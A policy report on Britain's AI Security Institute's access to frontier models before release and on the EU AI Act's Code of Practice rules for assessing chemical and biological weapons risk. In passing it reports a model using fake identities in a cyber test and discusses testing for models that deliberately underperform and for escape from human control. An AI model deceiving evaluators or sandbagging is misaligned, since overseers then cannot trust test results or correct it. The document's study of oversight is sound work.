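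It is hard to say how much difference this makes, because any convincing example would be secret. The drawbacks are easier to see. The residence rules exclude most foreign specialists, who include many of the best people in the field. Cleared testers also can't always give their reasons to the company they want to persuade, or to anyone else.

A government tester is also supposed to be independent, and Sunak argued for the institute on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But its independence is limited when those companies supply the models. HM Treasury's October plan, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), included measures to keep the country safe from threats. Under the plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed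 AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). These resources need not be cash, and they would support something that Britain presumably wants anyway. But they would give the government another reason to avoid a quarrel with two companies whose models it tests.

### The record of access before September 2026

The government says the institute has tested more than 30 models, but nobody can work out how complete that coverage was without knowing how many models the companies released or which ones they held back.

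In January 2026 the government declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release. A member of Parliament had asked, pointing out that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan replied in a written answer that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

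Ministers have not kept to this strictly. In April the institute received access to Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company had decided not to release to the public. According to The New York Times, it was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that the institute had tested Astra.

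The government names models that the institute has had access to and cites sensitivities when someone asks for a full list. Any ministry might do the same, but this biases the public record towards cases where the institute gained access. A company that quietly declined to share a minor model would probably never appear in that record.

In June the US government also showed how quickly it could intervene. Days after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company took both models offline, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). One peer said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

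The same month, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models, lasting up to 30 days before public release. The British institute would have no time to test a model before release if it had to wait for the US agencies to finish, they used the full 30 days, and the company then released the model at once.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received the model. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. US testing organisations did have access to the model.

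This was not a minor model for anyone worried about biological weapons. Anthropic designed it for cybersecurity and the life sciences, with looser safeguards than its public models, and offered it only to approved users. One of the two schemes for approving them, for life scientists, was developed together with the US government. (The model did not escape outside scrutiny altogether, since MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on its chemical and biological capabilities.)

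At first nobody fully explained the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office did not deny the Financial Times report, but said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked the decision to the institute's discovery in July that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a cyber test, though a reader might suspect retaliation. The worry in Britain, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, was that only the US government would review frontier models.

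A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

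The last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing record. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, and it tested Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US agencies had finished testing those models before the institute started, and the policy only required that they go first. The policy may instead have been newer than the official suggested, or OpenAI may not have followed it. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

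It is also uncertain which models the institute missed. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the White House request as covering all three and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had withheld in a month. City AM and Stan named only Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed anything about the September releases.

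| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the institute test it before release? | Days from release to reported reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Not applicable |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not, but unconfirmed | 19 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, but unconfirmed | 19 |

Opus 5.5 would be a significant omission, because Anthropic treats it as having capabilities relevant to known chemical or biological weapons. But missing it would be less serious than missing Mythos 5.1, because the institute can at least test the public version of Opus 5.5, with its safeguards on, like any other customer. It could not do that with Mythos 5.1, which is reserved for US organisations.

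On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed that the institute could again have unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier reports had not mentioned Google, and there is no sign that it held anything back. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters story, was more precise, reporting that US developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal left the companies free to share models again but did not give the institute any right to receive them.

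Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. That is a fair measure of the public row, but the gap in testing lasted at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1. Its true length is unknown because nobody has published the date of the White House request. It is also unclear whether the institute later tested Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September.

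One interruption of a few weeks does not prove that voluntary access has failed. The institute was testing OpenAI's best model the week Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, and the US government later gave way fairly quickly. But British officials had tended to say that the institute earned its access from the companies by being good at its job. The institute's work had not got worse between June and September, yet Anthropic still withheld the model from it, apparently because the US government had asked.

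### Would a British law have helped?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute would need legislation to compel access. A peer had already asked the government in June to let the institute delay or block dangerous releases. Whether such a law would have prevented the interruption depends on the model and on how firmly the US government insisted.

A British testing law would most naturally apply to models that companies offer in Britain. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 there, so such a law would not have covered the one model that the institute definitely missed. Parliament could extend the duty to any frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain, but this would be harder to enforce against a laboratory in San Francisco.

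A law might have made more difference with Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models. Butcher wrote that the White House had ordered the companies to stop sharing the models, but most reports called it a request, and a company can refuse such a request more easily if the law requires it to share. Each company could have told Washington that it must either give its models to British testers or keep them out of the British market. The US government might then have sped up its own review. The companies might also have chosen to launch late in Britain, which would have protected the institute's right to test but made British customers wait.

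A British law would have helped much less against a binding US order like the one in June. A company that faced contradictory orders from the two governments would probably obey the one that controls its headquarters, its staff and most of its computers. Google DeepMind might be a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, but its parent company is American. To overcome such an order, Britain would have had to persuade the Americans to change their minds, roughly as Narayan reportedly did in the autumn.

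## What does EU law require of developers?

The AI Act covers any company that offers one of the most capable general models in the EU, whereas companies can decline to work with Britain's institute. The Act contains almost no detail on how to assess or reduce the risk of biological or chemical weapons. That detail is in the Code of Practice, which lets each company decide how much biological risk is acceptable.

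### Which models the law covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which broadly means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general models. That is hard to judge before anyone has tested the model, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. (A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about a month to do that many.) The threshold was unchanged at the end of July 2026, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

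A company can calculate the number of operations in advance from the size of its planned training run. That is probably the threshold's main advantage, because the threshold is otherwise a crude guide to danger and doesn't measure biological knowledge.

Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the company learning that it will. The AI Office may therefore hear about a model while it is still in training, months before release. A model below the threshold can also enter the category if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can also designate a model that the company should have reported but didn't.

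Removing a model from the systemic-risk category is harder than placing it there. When a company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. If the Commission itself designated the model, the company can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

The duties apply to any model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there in the course of business, whether for money or free. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations in September, so the model was presumably not on the EU market then. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents available for ten years. If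 it believes the company is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Act excuses less capable open-weight models from some of the paperwork, but those in the systemic-risk category get no exemption.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules feared that the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rules, they said they had written the rules for only 5 to 15 companies. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability as well, and make it easier for companies to contest the presumption. That seems sensible for weapons risk, since reviewing reports on mediocre models would leave officials less time for frontier models.

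### The four duties

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it as a malicious user might and documenting the results. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, releasing or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

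The article does not mention weapons. It also sets no required number of tests, passing grade or level of risk at which a company has to stop.

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change these duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postpones the rules on high-risk uses and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives 27 July as the date it entered into force and contains no amendment to Articles 51 to 55.

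The new Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Code is therefore a little more firmly voluntary than before. The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and it may still write common rules of its own if it finds the code inadequate.

### What a company gets for following the Code

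Article 55 lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard with a special legal status. Under the Act, only companies that comply with a harmonised standard get a "presumption of conformity", and the recitals of the 2026 amending law confirm that codes of practice do not grant it. The earlier use of that term for what signatories get was therefore, strictly speaking, too strong. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, also wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

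Signatories get more predictable supervision. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they are following the Code, and to show some patience with companies that need time to put all of its measures in place. This is very useful to a company that would otherwise have to guess what "adequate" means, although the Commission could in principle still find that a signatory that followed the Code had broken the law.

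### How a company must assess the risk

The Code's Safety and Security chapter first requires a company to write a Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The company must finish it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the Framework, the company must estimate when it expects to build a more dangerous model than any it has now. It must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to release a model.

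For each model, the company first identifies the risks. It has some freedom in choosing them, but it must always assess four, including CBRN, which the Code defines as "Risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". The definition covers making such weapons accessible to more people and making them more harmful, at every stage from design to use. It includes helping an undergraduate make a known weapon they could not have made alone, helping a specialist make a worse one, and enabling a laboratory accident.

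The company then writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about, and models the path from the AI's help to the harm. A scenario about a lone novice calls for different tests from one about a well-funded group with trained staff. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate", a word the chapter relies on throughout.

The Code's examples of testing include question sets, practical tasks, attacks on the safeguards and studies of human uplift, but it does not require any particular one for biology. A company could apparently comply without testing novices in a laboratory, as long as its methods were state of the art and suited to the risk. The examples also include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", tests that stand in for secret information the company's own testers may not be allowed to see, though Britain's security-cleared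 testers have less need for them.

The rules are stricter about how hard testers must try. Testers must minimise the chance that they fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, and the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario would be. If the scenario involves a patient group with good software, quickly running through a list of questions won't be enough. The company must also test its safeguards under attack, and the more it relies on them, the more thorough the tests must be.

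The company uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the company must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The safeguards include security against theft, because someone who steals a model's parameters can make it stop refusing harmful requests. At a minimum, the company must plan for threats from its own staff and from non-government attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

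### Where the line of unacceptable risk lies

For CBRN, the Code requires each company to define its own "risk tiers", levels of danger expressed in terms of what a model can do. Tiers are mandatory for all four risks the Code names, though a company may use different criteria for some other risks if tiers don't suit. The Code does not prescribe the tiers, but they must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model has not reached. The company must then explain which safeguards each tier requires and why its approach keeps the risk acceptable.

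One company might require strong safeguards once a model can help novices with known weapons. A competitor might set a much higher threshold and require them only once a model can help specialists with new weapons. Both could in principle comply with the Code if they justified their choices. The AI Office could challenge a weak justification, but the Code contains no biological threshold that officials could show a company had crossed.

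A company can also change its standard later, including by relaxing it. It must give the AI Office the updated Framework with a note of what changed and why, and it must review the whole Framework at least once a year while it has a model on the market. These requirements make it harder to relax a standard quietly.

The company must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that did not draw out the model's full capabilities, safeguards that fail, and improvements in the model after the assessment. The Code does not specify the margin's size. The British institute gained nearly 10 points in cybersecurity just by improving a model's instructions and tools, which suggests that a margin of a point or two would often be too small.

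Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not explained what test result would have put Mythos 5.2 over its threshold for new weapons. Because tiers must be measurable, a signatory ought to be able to explain this at least to the AI Office, though it does not necessarily have to do so in public.

### The Model Report

The company records the whole process in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification. It includes all test results relevant to the risk, a comparison of the model with and without its safeguards, and an explanation of how the testers got their results. For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection prevents the company from choosing the most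 reassuring examples. Five examples are enough to reveal a badly designed test, but little else.

The report must also look six months ahead. The company describes how it intends to develop the model and what new safeguards it plans.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days later, but the company still sends an interim report straight away. This gives the company's reasons for releasing the model and any technical developments that change the wider risk. It need not contain the test results, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the biology results. Even when the full report arrives on time, nothing in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter requires the company to wait for a reply.

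A signatory may black out parts of the report only if national security law requires it. This exception could matter a great deal for weapons, since almost all the leading developers are American and some of their tests may involve information the US government wants to keep secret. A request from the White House, like the one in September to hold models back from the British institute, presumably would not justify blacking anything out.

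The company must update the report when something undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If a change to a released model undermines those reasons, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a better one in less than a month, or the model counts as similar to an earlier, safe one.

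### Outside testers

The Code requires a company to have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests, for CBRN and every other systemic risk it has identified. The company can go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

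The search exception may matter in practice for biology. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing AI models and good information security. Few organisations can have all three, and they may all be busy when several companies want to release models in the same month. Evaluators might also choose not to apply to a company with a reputation for being difficult. The Code has no rule for distinguishing that company from one that failed to find an evaluator through bad luck.

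Independence means that the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions. This does not seem to forbid the company from paying for the work, but it is unclear whether an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would qualify. The definition does not obviously exclude a foreign government body such as Britain's institute.

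Testers inside and outside the company are entitled to enough time, computing power and engineering help. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as a suitable period for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a strict minimum, but Britain has published less about how long its testers get. Four weeks is plenty for question sets and a serious attempt to break the safeguards, but too short for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston.

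Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning and relevant information about its training data. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's internal activity. The British institute wants much the same access and often doesn't get it. The word "appropriate" again weakens the provision, because the company makes the first judgment about what a given test needs.

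Separate rules cover testing after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It may not punish evaluators for what they find if they follow basic rules. Normally it may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, but a longer delay is allowed if publication would materially increase the risk. That exception would often, and rightly, apply to detailed findings about biological weapons.

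### Reusing results from a similar model

Companies release many minor versions of their models, and repeating every test for each would be wasteful. The Code therefore allows a company to compare a new model with a "safe reference model" instead. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full process, with an acceptable result and a Model Report filed with the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well. To use a competitor's model, it would need the parameters and everything else that a full assessment requires, so in practice companies can mostly use only their own models.

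The new model qualifies as similarly safe if it raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and risk-specific ability, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company has to judge this separately for each risk, so a model that is better at programming might still qualify for biological risk, but only if the programming gains don't show up in the tests of general ability or are too small to matter.

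If the model qualifies, the company can skip the external evaluators for that risk, both before and after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The new model can stay on sale in the meantime, unless there is another reason to withdraw it.

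A company may disregard a new model's small gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. Once that model has its own completed assessment and report, nothing appears to stop the company from using it as the reference for the next one. Over several models, small gains could therefore add up to a material increase in risk. The requirement to use a wide safety margin when the comparison is uncertain should slow this down, but a cap on the total gain in capability since the last externally tested model would be more reliable.

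### Serious incidents

A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a set number of days after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, even without proof.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
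| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

After that, the company reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days.

There is no separate reporting deadline for weapons incidents. A company would have 10 days to report a chemical attack that killed someone and 15 days to report one that only injured people. Oddly, it has longer to report a suspected poisoning than the theft of its model, although an outbreak of disease might disrupt hospitals badly enough to trigger the two-day deadline. These deadlines are maximums, and a sensible company would report much sooner.

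Foiled plots are a bigger gap, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. If a company discovers that a user got dangerous help from its model, and the police arrest the user before anyone is hurt, the Code would probably call this a "near miss". Near misses can oblige the company to update its Model Report within a reasonable time, but none of the four deadlines applies. For biological weapons, where the hope is to stop every attack before it happens, near misses may be the only incidents officials can learn from.

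### Who has signed

In September 2026, the official list on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore made the same commitments on biological risk as the full signatories, but it must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

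Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, more than are listed now. A company may withdraw at any time, but the Commission's page does not explain the difference. Many of the signatories are small and probably don't make models in the systemic-risk category, so for weapons risk the total matters less than the fact that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted the relevant chapter. Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI also published an account of how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

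A company that refuses to sign the Code, such as Meta, must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy Article 55. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since officials will know less about what they are doing.

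### An invented example

Suppose an American company called Tarn is training its first model in this category. Its Framework defines biological risk tiers by scores on a set of troubleshooting questions. The second tier begins at 60 out of 100, and the safety margin is five points, so Tarn treats any score of 55 or more as reaching it. The table assumes the rules stay as they are in December 2026.

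| Date in 2027 | What Tarn does | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Learns that training will pass 10^25 operations | The two weeks for notification begin |
| 18 January | Notifies the Commission and opens a public call for evaluators | Notification within two weeks; a call of 20 business days is the Code's example |
| 15 February | Completes its Framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
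| 22 February | Sends the Framework to the AI Office; testing begins | Five business days for the Framework |
| 19 March | Testing ends | The Code suggests at least 20 business days |
| 7 April | Releases the model and sends an interim report | Reasons for release due without delay |
| 28 April | Sends the full Model Report | At most 15 business days after release |
| 28 October | Sends an updated Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models |

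Tarn's own testers get a score of 51, well below the threshold of 60. The external evaluator has better tools and gets 57, which is within the margin, so Tarn has to treat the model as having reached the second tier. It does not have to abandon the model, but it promised in its Framework to add stronger filters and account monitoring at this tier. It adds them, has the testers attack them and repeats the assessment. On 2 April it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the release it appoints a representative in the EU, as every foreign company must.

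If Tarn had set the second tier at 70, the model's scores would have been well below it. Tarn could have released the model in March without the extra safeguards, and the dates and documents would have been much the same. Tarn would have had to justify the higher threshold in the Framework it sent to the AI Office in February, but the Code would not have required it to wait for the AI Office to agree.

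On 1 June the police tell Tarn that one of its customers used the model to prepare a fatal poisoning. Tarn's first report is due by 11 June and, unless it has resolved the incident by then, the next is due within four weeks of the first. Tarn must also check whether its reasons for releasing the model still hold. If they don't, it must correct the Model Report without waiting for October. If it can no longer judge the risk acceptable, it must also restrict or withdraw the model.

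## How does the European Commission check what developers tell it?

Nearly everything in a Model Report comes from the company that built the model or from testers the company chose. If the European Commission doubts what it reads, it can ask the company informally, demand documents or test the model itself. Scientists, business customers and whistleblowers can also warn the Commission of problems. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent two rounds of formal questions, but there was no public sign that it had used its power to test a model, for biological risk or anything else.

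| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must hand over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal dialogue | None needed | The AI Office and the company | Whatever it agrees to share |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance, or its scientific panel needs it | The Commission | Documents the Act requires, and any other information the request specifies |
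| Evaluation (Article 92) | Answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | Access to the model, possibly as deep as its own employees have |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | A majority of the panel | Nothing directly |
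| Complaint or whistleblower report | Someone suspects a breach of the Act | The person or company reporting it | Nothing directly |

### Informal dialogue

For the first year of the rules, the AI Office could do little more than hold "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discussed with companies how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It still prefers to start with these dialogues. In an answer headed *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which they are not sufficient.

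An engineer can probably explain an odd test result faster in conversation than in a letter that lawyers have checked, but the company chooses what to share. In March 2026 an AI Office official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Access to models also depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while it was still pushing for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Britain's institute, which had no legal powers either, got access to Mythos in April.

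Since August 2026, companies in these talks have known that the AI Office can respond to an unhelpful answer with a formal demand. This presumably makes the talks more useful, even when nobody mentions that possibility.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the company is complying. For example, if a Model Report summarised a trial with novices in two paragraphs, the Commission could presumably ask for the full results.

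A Commission request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026).

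These powers work best when the Commission already knows what to ask for. It can learn from documents that a company ran a biology test badly or left out an awkward result, but not what the model would have done in a test that nobody ran.

### Testing the model itself

The Commission's strongest tool for checking what developers tell it is its own evaluation of a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and in that case the text does not require it to request information first. A concern about biological weapons would fit this second purpose well, so the AI Office could in principle go straight to testing. It must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but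 doesn't need the Board's consent.

The Act says little about the kind of access a company must provide. The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it. Testers may be allowed to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and the Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. If employees can use a version that rarely refuses requests, the Commission should be able to get it too.

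This is much more than the British institute normally gets. With the parameters, the Commission's testers could presumably train the model further themselves and look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This matters more for biological and chemical weapons than for most other risks. A company that could read the testers' questions might train its model to do well on them, and the questions might reveal which threats worry officials most.

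The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from its scientific panel or through an ordinary public contract. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem in biology, because developers are most likely to hire the few organisations that can test a model for weapons risk. The developer may object to an expert on these grounds but cannot veto the appointment.

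### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, exists partly to alert the Commission to models it may not know it should be asking about. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

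An alert needs votes from at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an online copy of the panel's rules. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. It can demand documents or test the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

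Thirty-one votes could be hard to get for a biological risk because most panel members specialise in other fields. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists two members known for their biosecurity work, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. The others would have to take much of the biology on trust, as most of them presumably would with any specialised risk. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, but it was about models escaping human control. No alert about any risk appears to have become public.

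The European Commission opened three channels for reporting problems when enforcement began. Members of the public can complain about AI products that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with AI companies can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

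These channels are not well suited to an independent biologist who gets dangerous help from a chatbot. The public tool covers products, and only business customers can formally complain that a company has neglected its duties for the model itself. The biologist could still write to the AI Office or to a member of the panel.

The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable of the three for weapons risk. An employee may know that the company ran a second biology test, disliked the result and left it out of the Model Report. Outsiders would struggle to find this out otherwise, because the Commission can't easily ask for a test it doesn't know about.

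### Before a model reaches the EU market

The Commission probably can't force companies to let it evaluate models before release, though they may let it do so voluntarily. Some press accounts give it more power than it seems to have. For example, *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission "can evaluate models before release".

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a "general-purpose AI model". The Act's definition of that term, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Only a "provider" has to give access, and a provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market. On an ordinary reading, therefore, the Commission cannot yet demand to test a company's unreleased model.

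There are two reasons to think the Commission may be able to examine a model before its release. The Act imposes some duties before release, such as notifying the Commission of a model that is still in training. The July regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It would be strange if the Commission could stop a release but not examine the model first.

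Neither the duty to notify nor the power to order interim measures seems strong enough to change the answer. Under the duty to notify, the Commission receives a notice and some supporting information, but not access to the model. Interim measures require an urgent risk of serious damage and a finding that the company appears to have broken the law, and they might be meant to stop further supply of a model that is already out. An implementing regulation also can't extend the Act's scope.

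Requests for information are less clear-cut. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already providers because they have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask how they manage risk across all their models. Some of the answers would probably cover models still in development. A company making its first model could argue that it doesn't have to answer yet.

So the Commission can talk to a company or hear from a whistleblower at any stage, and can probably ask an established company some formal questions about a coming model. Compelled testing appears to start only when the model goes on the EU market. Even then the AI Office has to consult the Board, the Commission has to adopt a decision and the company has to set up the access, so the public would probably have the model for weeks before the first biology result. (Whether the law reaches models that a company only uses internally is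 a separate dispute.)

### Who would do the chemical and biological testing

The Commission has hired outside specialists for most of this work. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, in six lots, for technical help with systemic risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) listed the subjects as CBRN risk, cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical aspects".

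FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced the award on 2 February. FAR.AI's main partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, a British research organisation, is a subcontractor and will help work out how attacks might happen. The other subcontractors are Nemesys Insights, which covers CBRN threats, and Equistamp, which builds the software for running tests.

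Over three years the consortium is to deliver:

- risk models, scenarios and thresholds, which it will develop in workshops with the AI Office;
- tests for those scenarios, and standard ways of reporting the results;
- assessments of frontier models, including attempts to defeat their safeguards;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and methods.

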